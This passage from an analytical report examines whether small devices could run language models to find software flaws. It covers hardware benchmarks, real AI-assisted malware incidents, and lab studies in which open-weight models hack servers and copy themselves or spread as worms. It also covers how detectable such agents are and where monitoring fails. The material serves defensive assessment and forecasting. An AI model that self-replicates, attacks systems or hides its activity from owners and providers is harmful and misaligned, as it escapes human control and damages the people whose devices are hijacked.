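That estimate assumes the phone never slows down, but it would. Cai and colleagues started each test with a cool phone. Under continuous load, the iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed by the third run, and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over twenty runs.

Heat is a problem for the Raspberry Pi too, even with its fan. When Liao and colleagues had it answer questions about images for half an hour, it reached its temperature limit after 14 to 17 minutes and then generated text 24% more slowly. The Hailo chip kept the board about 30 degrees cooler and didn't slow down.

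Measurements of some of this hardware differ. Renney and colleagues report only 0.3 tokens a second for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a plain Raspberry Pi 5, less than a twentieth of the speed Liao and colleagues measured. The 2025 study found speeds of 5 to 15 tokens a second for models of up to this size, so the 0.3 probably reflects a problem with the setup. Renney and colleagues' claim that the Hailo chip makes the Pi up to 40 times more efficient depends on these slow results. Liao and colleagues measured a gain of a little under threefold.

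The Hailo chip's speed is less certain. The table lists 22.3 tokens a second, but for a very similar model, Tummalapalli and colleagues measured 6.9 and Renney and colleagues measured 6.3. Hailo's own figure for that model is 6.8. At those speeds, the add-on would be no faster than the Pi's main processor, though it would still save power. Two of the three groups measured a power draw of about 6 watts. Tummalapalli and colleagues report 1.9 watts for the board and chip together, which can't be right because they also list 3.5 watts for the board when idle.

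The M5Stack module is the closest of these devices to low-power Internet-of-Things hardware. It draws about 1.4 watts, so a manufacturer could build it into a camera or a sensor hub and leave it running all day. The module would need 45 days and 1.6 kWh to write 10 million tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It couldn't run the 3-billion-parameter model that Renney and colleagues tried on the other boards. Ordinary cameras don't contain such a module, and a software update can't add one to the cameras already in people's homes.

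### What quantisation costs

All the estimates so far assume 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, the 20-billion-parameter model would shrink to 5 GB and fit on an 8 GB board, and the 3-billion-parameter model would shrink to 0.75 GB. The smaller sizes would help only if the models kept enough of their ability.

Models keep most of their coding ability when quantised to 4 bits. Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Quantize with Confidence?*, applied six quantisation methods to two code models with about 7 billion parameters, had the models write Python and Java programs, and tested whether the programs worked. Correctness mostly held up. The best method, AQLM, did as well as the original model or better, while QuIP# lost the most, particularly on complicated requests. The security of the code hardly changed.

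Afrin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Giagnorio and colleagues that tried AQLM on models of up to 34 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the models needed about 70% less memory without a significant loss in performance. At 2 or 3 bits they did notably worse, although adjusting the compression to code and then training the models further recovered part of the loss. Another study cited by Afrin and colleagues found a larger drop for less common programming languages, which could matter for firmware if it contains code in such a language.

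*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested how often models of several sizes suggest software packages that don't exist. Quantised models invented packages more often than unquantised ones, and at 4 bits a larger share of the real packages they suggested had known vulnerabilities. A model that invents packages more often might also report more flaws that don't exist, but the study didn't test this.

On phone chips, developers can also store the model's intermediate results with less precision. Cai and colleagues found that this more than doubled the speed of two Llama models and cut the energy per token by more than half. But it raised the models' perplexity, a measure of their error in predicting ordinary text, by 5 to 21%.

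None of these studies measured how quantisation affects finding vulnerabilities. Writing a working function is a different skill from noticing that a comparison is backwards, so quantisation that barely affects the first could do more harm to the second. Small models already have trouble with long reasoning, where one mistake can spoil every later step, so they may be less able to tolerate a further loss of ability.

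### Storing, compiling and running the target

Besides running the model, the device has to store the program it is examining, and it usually has to compile and run that program to prove a flaw.

At about 40 bytes a line, the source code of FreeBSD's kernel takes up around 300 MB. That fits easily on a Raspberry Pi's memory card but not in a router's 16 MiB of flash. The median project in CyberGym-E2E would take up about 25 MB, which is also too big for the router. A router could download one file at a time and discard it afterwards, but it would have to download many files again whenever it checked whether other code made a suspected flaw harmless.

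The harness itself needs very little computing power. AISLE's scanner is a single Python file of about 1,700 lines. Much of it only interprets the model's answers, because GPT-5.4 nano couldn't reliably put its findings in the format AISLE asked for. A smaller model would probably need at least as much code for this.

Compiling is much more demanding. A full modern compiler needs tens or hundreds of megabytes of storage, and compiling a large project can take gigabytes of memory and hours of processor time even on a good desktop computer. An ordinary router doesn't have enough storage or memory for this. A single-board computer can compile small and medium-sized programs. Someone could also compile the program beforehand on a faster computer, but that won't work if the agent has to build its own test versions.

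Running the target may take a few megabytes of memory if it is a small command-line program, but a browser or a virtual machine with its own kernel needs far more. AddressSanitizer adds to this because it keeps a record of which parts of memory the program may use. AISLE's scanner avoided this memory use, but to confirm the 26-year-old FreeBSD error, AISLE wrote a separate test that triggered it under AddressSanitizer.

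Validation can also take longer than the search, as in Forescout's study, where it took 80 of the 90 hours. Fuzzing is the most extreme case, and each machine in DARPA's 2016 contest had a rack of servers for this kind of work. The benchmarks of small boards timed only the model, so there are no comparable figures for compiling or fuzzing on them.

A router could at least test a program already installed on it, if the test needs little memory. But the router would still need a model running elsewhere to do the reasoning, and if the test crashed an important program, the router could lose its connection to that model.

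A microcontroller can't do even this much. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) notes that these chips run their firmware directly or under a very simple operating system. They normally can't load a separate program and detect when it fails. Many also lack the protection that keeps one program's crash from affecting another, so a test that triggers a crash could crash the whole device.

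A single-board computer with 8 or 16 GB of memory can do all of these jobs for a modest target, but the jobs slow each other down. Liao and colleagues ran a model on a Raspberry Pi's processor while keeping the processor fully busy with other calculations. The model wrote 45% more slowly, and the other calculations ran at about half their normal speed. When the model ran on the Hailo chip instead, it slowed by only 12% and the other calculations by 5%. A board with such a chip could therefore search one file while compiling or testing another. None of the searches described so far did all of this on a single board.

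## Whether defenders would notice: incidents and laboratory demonstrations

A Raspberry Pi 5 would need five to eleven weeks to search a program the size of FreeBSD's kernel, which is plenty of time for someone to notice. Who might notice depends on where the model runs and who owns the device.

### Hidden from whom

People who call such a search "hidden" may mean hidden from the company running the model, from anyone watching the network, or from the device's owner.

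| Who might notice | If the model runs in a data centre | If the model runs on the device |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the model | every request and every answer | nothing |
| Someone watching the network | regular traffic to an outside server | a download of a gigabyte or more, then little until results leave |
| The device's owner | very little | less free storage, heat, slower service |

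A company that runs a model for customers can refuse a request, close an account or tell the authorities. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic could see this because the spies were using its model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have received their requests.

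Running a model locally hides an attacker's search from the model's provider, but makes it more visible to anyone watching the network and to the device's owner. The device has to obtain both the model and the code it will search, and a network observer could see them arrive. The owner could also notice the extra work the device is doing.

Whether a device's owner would notice matters only if the device is hijacked. Anyone can buy a single-board computer, download an open-weight model and search published code at home, and no defender would have a reason to look. Most of what follows is about hijacked devices.

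### Attacks seen so far

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, reported the first malicious programs it had seen using language models while they ran, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, but these programs used a model to write scripts during the attack. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a state-sponsored group used PROMPTSTEAL in real operations. Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described another such program, HONESTCUE, which sends its requests to Gemini, a model that Google itself runs.

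Programs like these can be small enough to run on almost any connected device, but they depend on a company that can read their requests and cut off their access.

PromptLock, which the security company ESET reported in 2025, came closer to working alone. It was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands money, and it used an open-weight model running locally to generate its scripts. But it turned out to be an academic prototype that nobody had used in an attack.

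Google Threat Intelligence Group described a more ambitious system in the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts found an exposed server with a set of cooperating agents called exploit_agent. The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit for it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human in the loop.

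These flaws were not zero-days, since the updates had already fixed them. There is little evidence of damage. Data on the server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that the data doesn't show how many sites the operator broke into. Comments in Russian don't establish where the operator was.

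The server connected to several frontier models and several local ones. "Local" means that the operator could run the models without an outside company, though not necessarily on a small device.

Other attackers have been using agent tools built for authorised security testing. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. Google's analysts write that such tools "trade stealth for velocity". *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that they leave "recognizable identifiers" and "code-level traces". Google now has rules for detecting ARTEX by its behaviour and the volume of its activity. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, also report distinct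 traces in the campaigns they tracked for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

These reports probably make AI-run attacks look easier to detect than they are, because analysts can describe only the attacks they found. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left the server exposed, and a more careful operator might still be undetected. Google also expects the tools to become stealthier.

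As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented attack in which the language model ran on a router, camera or other small device. You et al. reviewed the main incidents of 2025 and 2026 and concluded that they relied on very large models or outside services. Few people look for language models on small devices, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. The devices' limited memory is a better reason to believe this, at least for ordinary routers and cameras.

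### What the laboratory studies add

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI models were too large to embed in malware. Three studies published later that year are relevant to this judgement because each gave open-weight models control of an attack and did not rely on an outside AI company for this.

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) tested whether a model could break into a server, copy itself there and start running. In June, Guan and colleagues reported on a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that uses a language model to plan each attack. In August, You and colleagues tried a much smaller model on a PC.

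| Study | Hardware for the model | Result | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B | two data-centre graphics chips with 80 GB each | working copy in 9 of 47 attempts (19%) | web applications with one easy flaw each |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | one such chip | working copy in 16 of 48 attempts (33%) | the same |
| Guan and colleagues | one such chip | copied itself to 20.4 of 33 machines on average (62%) | a simulated company network with planted flaws |
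| You and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | a Windows PC | 6 of 55 tasks (11%) | one system built to be easy to attack |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show that one model was better than another. Air and colleagues leave out attempts in which the model refused. With those included, the smaller Qwen model succeeded in 27% of attempts and the larger one in 7%. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so the higher figures that leave out refusals are more relevant to deliberate misuse.

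Many of the worm's attempts also failed. Guan and colleagues ran it for seven days in each of 15 trials. It identified the right weakness in 82% of its attempts but gained full control in only 44%. It still reached most of the network because many copies kept attacking.

The result in You et al. is weaker than 11% suggests. The model succeeded on the same two services in every run, and in both cases the scan results practically contained the answer. Ordinary software had already ranked the services by how promising they were, and You et al. acknowledge that this software might have done as well without the model. People have also been publishing guides to the target since 2010, so the model may have memorized the solutions.

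Conditions were easy in all three studies. In the worm study, every target had at least one weakness, every machine could reach every other, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other defence. Air and colleagues told the model which server to attack, and their servers also had no defences. In the study by You and colleagues, the model and its controller ran outside the target, so the study did not test whether a program containing a model could run unnoticed on a victim's machine.

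None of the studies measured detection. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to hide its activity. It left consistent signs that a monitoring system could look for, such as connections on unusual ports and the same passwords appearing on one machine after another. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Traditional worms can spread much faster, so defenders would have had more time to react to this one.

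Speed was less of a limit in the other replication study, by Air and colleagues. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and in one test, Qwen3.6-27B spread across three further servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But each of these servers had a suitable graphics chip and a flaw that was easy to exploit, and the model did not have to find them. Finding such servers on the internet could take far longer.

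The Safety Report's judgement is still literally true. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 GB, and even an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Malware is usually thousands of times smaller. But model size is less of an obstacle than this might suggest, because a program doesn't need to contain the model that directs it. In the worm study, devices without a graphics chip, including simulated Internet-of-Things devices, sent their queries to hijacked machines that had one.

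That arrangement avoids outside AI companies but doesn't solve the memory problem on small devices. An infected camera would launch attacks while a server elsewhere ran the AI model. The worm attacked weaknesses that the researchers had planted, mostly of well-known kinds, so the study is not evidence that small devices can discover new software flaws.

### What running a model changes on a small device

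Suppose a small business controls its door locks with a Raspberry Pi 5 that has 8 GB of memory, and someone hijacks the device and installs a 3-billion-parameter model on it. These are the main changes the owner or a network administrator could look for.

| Sign | Approximate size | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 1.5 GB for the model, plus the code to be searched | someone watching the network |
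| Storage | the same files | someone who checks the device's free space |
| Memory | at least 1.5 GB, and more for long texts | someone who logs in to the device |
| Processor | close to full load for weeks | monitoring software, or someone who logs in |
| Heat | temperature limit within about a quarter of an hour | someone near the device, especially if it has a fan |
| Power | about 9 watts, up from about 3.5 when idle | someone with a meter at the socket |
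| Slower service | other demanding programs at about half speed | anyone who uses the device |

Owners could easily miss some of these signs. An extra 5.5 watts comes to about 4 kWh a month, which would add roughly a dollar to the electricity bill. The door locks need hardly any computing, so they might keep working normally. Anyone who logged in and checked the list of running programs would notice the load immediately, but many owners never log in after setting up the device.

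The model's download is probably the best early warning. In 2025, a Russia-linked hacking group called COLDRIVER used malware that installed a full copy of the programming language Python on each victim's computer. Google considered this "noisy" and likely to attract suspicion, according to The Hacker News' *Google Identifies Three New Russian Malware Families Created by COLDRIVER Hackers* (2025), and the group soon abandoned the approach. A Python installation is very roughly 100 MB, so the 3-billion-parameter model would be about 15 times as large.

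Whether a 1.5 GB download stands out depends on the device. A laptop can download that much in an ordinary system update. A security camera that streams video at 2 megabits a second sends more than 20 GB a day but normally receives very little, so a large incoming file would be unusual. Nobody expects a door lock to receive a large model or run a graphics chip under heavy load, but Air and colleagues point out that both are routine in companies that develop AI, which makes an unwanted copy harder to spot there.

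A remote model would cause much less disturbance. The 100 million tokens of code in the worked example are about 400 MB of text, less than a third the size of the model, and the device would need little memory or processing power to send it. The network's defenders could still notice a door lock connecting to a model's servers. But You and colleagues expect that running a model on a victim's machine would be "far more conspicuous" than anything in their test. Their figures of less than 1% of a processor and under 50 MB of memory cover only the software that controlled the model, so they aren't evidence that running the model there would be hard to notice.

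### How well monitoring works

Security software on an ordinary computer looks for suspicious files and behaviour. Routers and cameras often can't run such software, so researchers have tried watching them from outside.

One way to detect malware on small devices is to measure their power use. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) monitored the electricity that embedded medical and industrial devices drew from the socket, and trained software to recognise when malware was running. The software was at least 94% accurate for malware it had been trained on and at least 85% for unfamiliar malware.

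If infections are rare, most alarms from a system with 85% accuracy would be false. Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 devices, 10 of which are infected, and the system is wrong 15% of the time for clean and infected devices alike. It would catch eight or nine of the infected devices and raise about 150 false alarms. A language model should be easier to detect than most malware because it keeps the processor busy for much longer, but the study didn't test one.

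Defenders can also learn each device's normal network traffic and watch for changes. These are easier to recognise on a thermostat or a doorbell than on a laptop, because such devices contact the same few servers in much the same way every day. Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018), in *N-BaIoT*, tested this on nine commercial devices, including cameras, doorbells and a thermostat. They infected the devices with two well-known programs for building botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. Their system detected every attack, on average within about a fifth of a second, with a mean false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. At that rate, a network running 1,000 checks an hour would produce about seven false alarms in that time.

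That success depended on the infected devices scanning for new victims and flooding other computers with traffic, which a thermostat doesn't normally do. A device that only read code would send almost nothing while it worked. The same system might flag the initial download, or the first attempt to use a flaw against another machine, but it would have little to detect in the weeks between.

Device makers can help by publishing a list of the connections a product needs. An internet standard from 2019, *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* by Lear, Droms and Romascanu, defines a format for such lists, so that a router can block everything else. This would stop a camera from fetching an AI model from an unlisted site, even if no one recognised the model. It works only if the maker publishes an accurate list and the router supports the standard.

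Defenders may also be able to detect agents by their behaviour. The controller in You and colleagues' test easily detected when the model repeated failed commands or used a tool on the wrong kind of service. You and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such sequences of actions, since an agent's exact commands change from run to run. Their test didn't measure how often normal administrators would set off the same alarm. Better models would also make fewer of these mistakes.

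No one appears to have published error rates for detecting a language model on a router, camera or single-board computer. The studies of power and traffic suggest detection should be possible, but they don't show how often it would succeed in a real building with many kinds of devices.

Many places have no monitoring at all. Companies with security teams usually watch their servers and laptops more closely than their cameras, and hardly any households watch their networks. You et al. expect small businesses, schools, local governments and charities to be the least likely to catch even a clumsy agent. The 10-day median cited by Air et al. comes from intrusions at organisations that eventually found out. A search on a single board would take several times as long, so a company might well interrupt it, but at home it could run until the device broke.

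### Whether attackers need discovery on the device

Attackers rarely need to run their search for flaws on the devices they hijack. If 100,000 cameras run the same software, a flaw in that software affects all of them. An attacker can search a copy of the software on a fast computer and use any flaw they find against every camera. Searching on each camera would repeat the same work 100,000 times on much worse hardware.

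The search is also cheap. AISLE spent less than $100 on model charges for all its tests, including its scan of FreeBSD's kernel. Criminals can pay even less because they sell one another access to models through stolen accounts. Google's analysts found prices between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. At those prices, the 110 million tokens in the worked example would cost between $11 and $2,750.

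An attacker with a thousand hijacked boards could, in principle, divide a kernel among them and finish searching it in a couple of hours. But that would require a thousand large downloads onto other people's devices. Any one of those downloads could expose the operation, and the attacker may save less than $100 by using the boards.

Many attackers don't need new flaws. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes a botnet that took over cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common logins, mostly factory defaults. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. Skill at reading code wouldn't have helped the attackers much, because the owners had never changed their passwords.

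This was still broadly true in 2026. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat team, said attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Guan and colleagues also argue that most real attacks rely on disclosed flaws, missing updates and badly configured systems, so they built their worm around those. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits, up sharply from an average of 8 a month in 2025, but organisations were publishing thousands of new CVE records every month. Each of those is a potential way into any device whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Small devices often go years without updates, and some never receive any.

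In a few situations, an attacker would still gain an advantage by running the search for vulnerabilities on the device, or at least inside the victim's network.

The clearest case is a network with no outside connection, as in some factories and military sites. A program that got in, for example on a memory stick, couldn't query a remote model. The attacker could find flaws in common software beforehand, so a local search would be worthwhile only for software that exists nowhere else or for weaknesses in how the site configured its machines. Guan and colleagues' worm identified configuration weaknesses, such as default passwords and exposed services, in 83% of cases, but it needed a data-centre graphics chip.

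Defenders can also create such a situation themselves, because a company that discovers an intrusion often cuts the connection between the infected machines and the attacker. Malware that depends on a remote model then stops adapting, while malware with its own model could keep looking for another way through the network. A search that took weeks would be of little use at that point, but checking one small program for vulnerabilities could take less than a day on a single-board computer.

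If AI companies get better at refusing harmful requests and closing stolen accounts, attackers could find local models more attractive. An attacker who lost access to the companies' models would probably move to an open-weight model on a rented or hijacked server before trying to fit one onto a camera. Small devices would become the better choice only if server owners also started checking what their customers run, or if sufficiently capable models became small enough to run on a device without its owner noticing.

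## How fast the requirements are falling, and what forecasts can be made

For a small device to search for flaws as well as today's best models, open-weight models must catch up with closed ones, and small open-weight models must catch up with large ones. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up on security work. The evidence on small models comes mostly from general tests, so any forecast of when small devices will reach this level depends on untested assumptions.

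### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the security tests it uses for closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, the better of the two, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

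The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on company networks, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought a much bigger jump in April.

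CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agrees with the lower figure. It also found in tests that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in security ability.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI put the same model about four months behind, according to Lbath and colleagues, so the choice of tests alone can change the estimate by two or three months.

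Lbath and colleagues also made two estimates of their own. They compared scores on twelve security benchmarks, and they looked up when someone first documented an open-weight model finding flaws in real software unaided.

| Estimate | What it compares | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of security tests | 6 to 7 |
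| Lbath and colleagues, benchmarks | record scores on twelve benchmarks | about 8 (5.4 to 10.0) |
| Lbath and colleagues, real software | first unaided search with mostly correct results | 9.9 (7.8 to 15.9) |
| Lbath and colleagues, real software | first unaided search with expert precision | 13.7 (at least 5.0) |

The last two delays are longer because they include the time people took to build a harness, run a search and publish the results. They also depend on a few early cases. The 9.9-month delay is measured from XBOW's disputable result in June 2025, and without that result the delay is 7.8 months. Lbath and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, and 4 to 8 months is probably a better estimate for the models themselves.

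This is quick, but it only makes the ability available on servers. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 GB at 4 bits each. That is more than 20 times the memory of the largest Raspberry Pi.

### From servers to a single graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, then under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from July 2025, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

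Epoch AI doesn't appear to have updated this estimate. The closest thing to an update for security work is Georgian's comparison, in which the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 found slightly more flaws in a web application than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier, in April 2026. That result fits the 2025 estimate, but it covers only one model and one application.

Neither result is much evidence about small devices. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, about 250 times as much as a router with 128 MiB, and moves data about 100 times as fast as a Raspberry Pi 5. The smallest open model in Epoch AI's data has 4.2 billion parameters and would take up 2.1 GB at 4 bits per parameter, about 16 times the router's memory. Developers also have more reason to make the best possible model for a 32 GB card, because many of their users own one and hardly anybody is asking for a model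 that runs on a router.

### The densing law

A forecast for small devices depends on how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability is falling. The best-known estimate is the "densing law", which Xiao, Cai and colleagues derived from 29 open-weight models in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024).

They define a model's density as

ρ = N_eff / N

A model's density is its effective size, N_eff, divided by its actual number of parameters, N. Its effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 4.

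To find the effective size, the team trained a series of small reference models and measured how prediction error fell as model size increased. It then used existing models to work out which test score corresponds to which error. This let the team convert any model's test score into a prediction error, and that error into an effective size.

The highest density at any time followed a steady trend:

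ln ρ_max = A × t + B

Here t is the date in days, and A and B are constants. With A at about 0.007, the density doubles every ln 2 / 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. The number of parameters needed for a given score therefore halves in the same time. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, released in February 2024, did at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released in September 2023.

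*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in November 2025. Later papers give the rate as 3.3 or 3.5 months, a difference too small to matter here.

The rate may not apply to finding vulnerabilities, because the five tests behind it cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and writing short programs. None requires a model to search a large body of code. Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

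The team's largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of any larger model is an extrapolation. The conversion also becomes unreliable near the top of a test, where a slightly higher score can mean a far larger effective size. If developers of small models train for these particular tests, density will rise faster than real ability. The team also has some interest in the result because it develops the MiniCPM models for small devices, as Tsinghua University points out.

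Price trends suggest what a slower rate might be. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If smaller models explained the whole fall, model size would have halved every 3.6 to 5.2 months. But cheaper hardware and competition explain part of it, so size must have shrunk more slowly.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about sixfold a year. That computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If developers reduced both by the same factor, the number of parameters would halve about every 9 months, or every 4.6 months if they reduced only the parameters.

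A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much faster rate. If parameters and training text shrank equally, a 60-fold yearly gain would halve the parameters about every 4 months. But a commenter on the post points out that training is no longer a good measure of the total computation, because models now reason at length when people use them. This matters a great deal for small devices, because a small model that catches up with a larger one by writing ten times as many tokens fits in less memory but takes much longer.

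### From 27 billion parameters to 350 million

Qwen 3.8 is a reasonable starting point for extrapolation because it is the smallest general-purpose model with a strong result in searching real software for vulnerabilities. A model with 350 million parameters is a reasonable target because it fits on a single-board computer with 1 GiB of memory.

The number of halvings between them is

log2(27 billion / 350 million) = log2(77) = 6.3

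The next table shows how long the halvings would take at three possible rates: roughly the densing law's, half that rate, and one halving a year. The other rows use model sizes that would fit on other devices.

| Parameters | Device with enough memory | Halvings | Months at 3.5 per halving | At 7 | At 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | single-board computer, 8 GB | 3.2 | 11 | 22 | 38 |
| 350 million | single-board computer, 1 GiB | 6.3 | 22 | 44 | 75 |
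| 100 million | router or camera, 128 MiB | 8.1 | 28 | 57 | 97 |
| 1 million | microcontroller, about 1 MB | 14.7 | 52 | 103 | 177 |

A 350-million-parameter model would match Qwen 3.8 in October 2028 at the fastest rate, August 2030 at the middle rate, or March 2033 at the slowest, counting from December 2026.

This forecast assumes that the number of parameters needed for security work halves at a steady rate, that it will keep doing so, and that somebody will train the small models. The densing law covers models released from 2023 to late 2024, and even the fastest case extends the trend by about the length of that period.

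Security tests can't yet provide a better estimate of the rate. In Georgian's test, Qwen 3.8 found more flaws than GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from April 2026. If GLM-5.1 is about as large as its successor GLM-5.2, the model size needed for this result would have halved nearly five times in about half a year, far faster than under the densing law. But Qwen 3.8 may have done better only because its developers trained it better for this kind of work.

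The rate could also rise if AI systems take over more of the research that makes models efficient. Epoch AI expects that a doubling in the speed of progress would show up in its capability scores within two to three months. If the rate doubled at the start, the 44 months would fall to 22.

### Memory, prices and old devices

Devices could also gain memory while the models' requirements fall. Xiao and colleagues argue that the two trends multiply, since chips of the same price become more powerful while models need less. This applies to laptops and phones, but less to embedded chips, whose makers mostly use technical progress to cut cost and power consumption, as Bormann notes.

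Single-board computers have gained memory quickly. The first Raspberry Pi had 256 MB in 2012, and the largest has had 16 GB since 2025, a doubling about every two years. Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly. The Raspberry Pi 5 can move about a third more data per second than the Raspberry Pi 4, released in 2019. Newer boards can therefore hold much larger models but can't generate text much faster.

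Some routers already have far more memory than OpenWrt requires. The OpenWrt One, on sale since late 2024, has 1 GB and could hold a 350-million-parameter model. A forecast for routers has to estimate when that much memory will be normal in cheap ones.

Memory prices have recently risen. AI data centres compete for the same memory chips, and in December 2025 Raspberry Pi raised the price of its 16 GB board from $120 to $145, citing the cost of memory. It raised prices again in February 2026. When memory is expensive, a manufacturer has even less reason to put 1 GB in a router that works with 128 MiB. If prices stay high for several years, the devices' limited memory will probably delay the spread of this ability more than the models' limitations will.

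Old devices cause a further delay because their owners usually can't add memory. If people kept routers for seven years and replaced them at an even rate, and every new router from January 2029 had enough memory, half of the routers in use would have it by mid-2032. But someone who wants to run a search on one device needs only that device to be new enough.

### What a small model can hold

The densing law may not apply to everything a model needs for this work. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills from facts. Better training can fit a skill, such as following instructions, into fewer parameters. But a model has to store facts it can't work out, such as the year a university was founded.

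Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but newer models did hardly any better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, the monthly gain was about a tenth of what the densing law predicts, and the data are also consistent with no gain at all.

Earlier studies that Li cites found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a 350-million-parameter model could hold at most about 90 to 175 MB of facts, while Qwen 3.8 could hold 7 to 14 GB. Compressing the model further doesn't raise this limit, because a model stored at 2 bits per parameter can't contain more than 2 bits of information per parameter.

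It is unclear how much this limits a search for flaws. Knowledge of the common kinds of programming mistake would take up very little of 90 MB. Detailed knowledge of thousands of libraries, protocols and chips would take up far more, and a model without information about a library function may miss a flaw in the code that calls it. Li also found that the number of total parameters predicts a model's factual knowledge better than the number of active parameters. That fits the Qwen3.5 scores in VLoc Bench, where a model with more total but fewer active parameters did better.

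Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that larger models aren't always better for security. In their theory, a large model is so good at predicting what a text should say that it internally corrects the oddity that signals an attack, so a mid-sized model would do best.

The evidence for this theory, which would be good news for anyone hoping to use smaller models, is thin. Among twelve models from different developers, scores on a security test peaked at a middle size, but this could easily be because of differences in training. In a separate experiment with models trained on the same data, the larger ones represented normal and malicious web requests more similarly, which doesn't show that they were worse at telling the requests apart. The theory also assumes that the later parts of a model receive only the corrected version of the text, and Tan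 and colleagues acknowledge that their main formula is an assumption. In VLoc Bench, the largest open-weight model had the highest score of the general-purpose ones. Nothing in the theory suggests that the best size is near 350 million parameters.

### Room for the code

A smaller model still needs memory for the code it is reading. A 100-million-parameter model takes 50 MB at 4 bits, which leaves about 17 MB for text on a 128 MiB router. That would hold about 600 tokens, or 60 lines of code, at the 28 KB per token that Qwen 2.5 1.5B needs. A smaller model would need less memory per token, but the harness's instructions have to fit in the same space.

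Even small models found the flaw in the FreeBSD function, which is about sixty lines long, but the smallest models in VulnGym failed on flaws with longer paths. An agent can read the code in pieces and keep notes, but it must be capable enough to decide what to write down.

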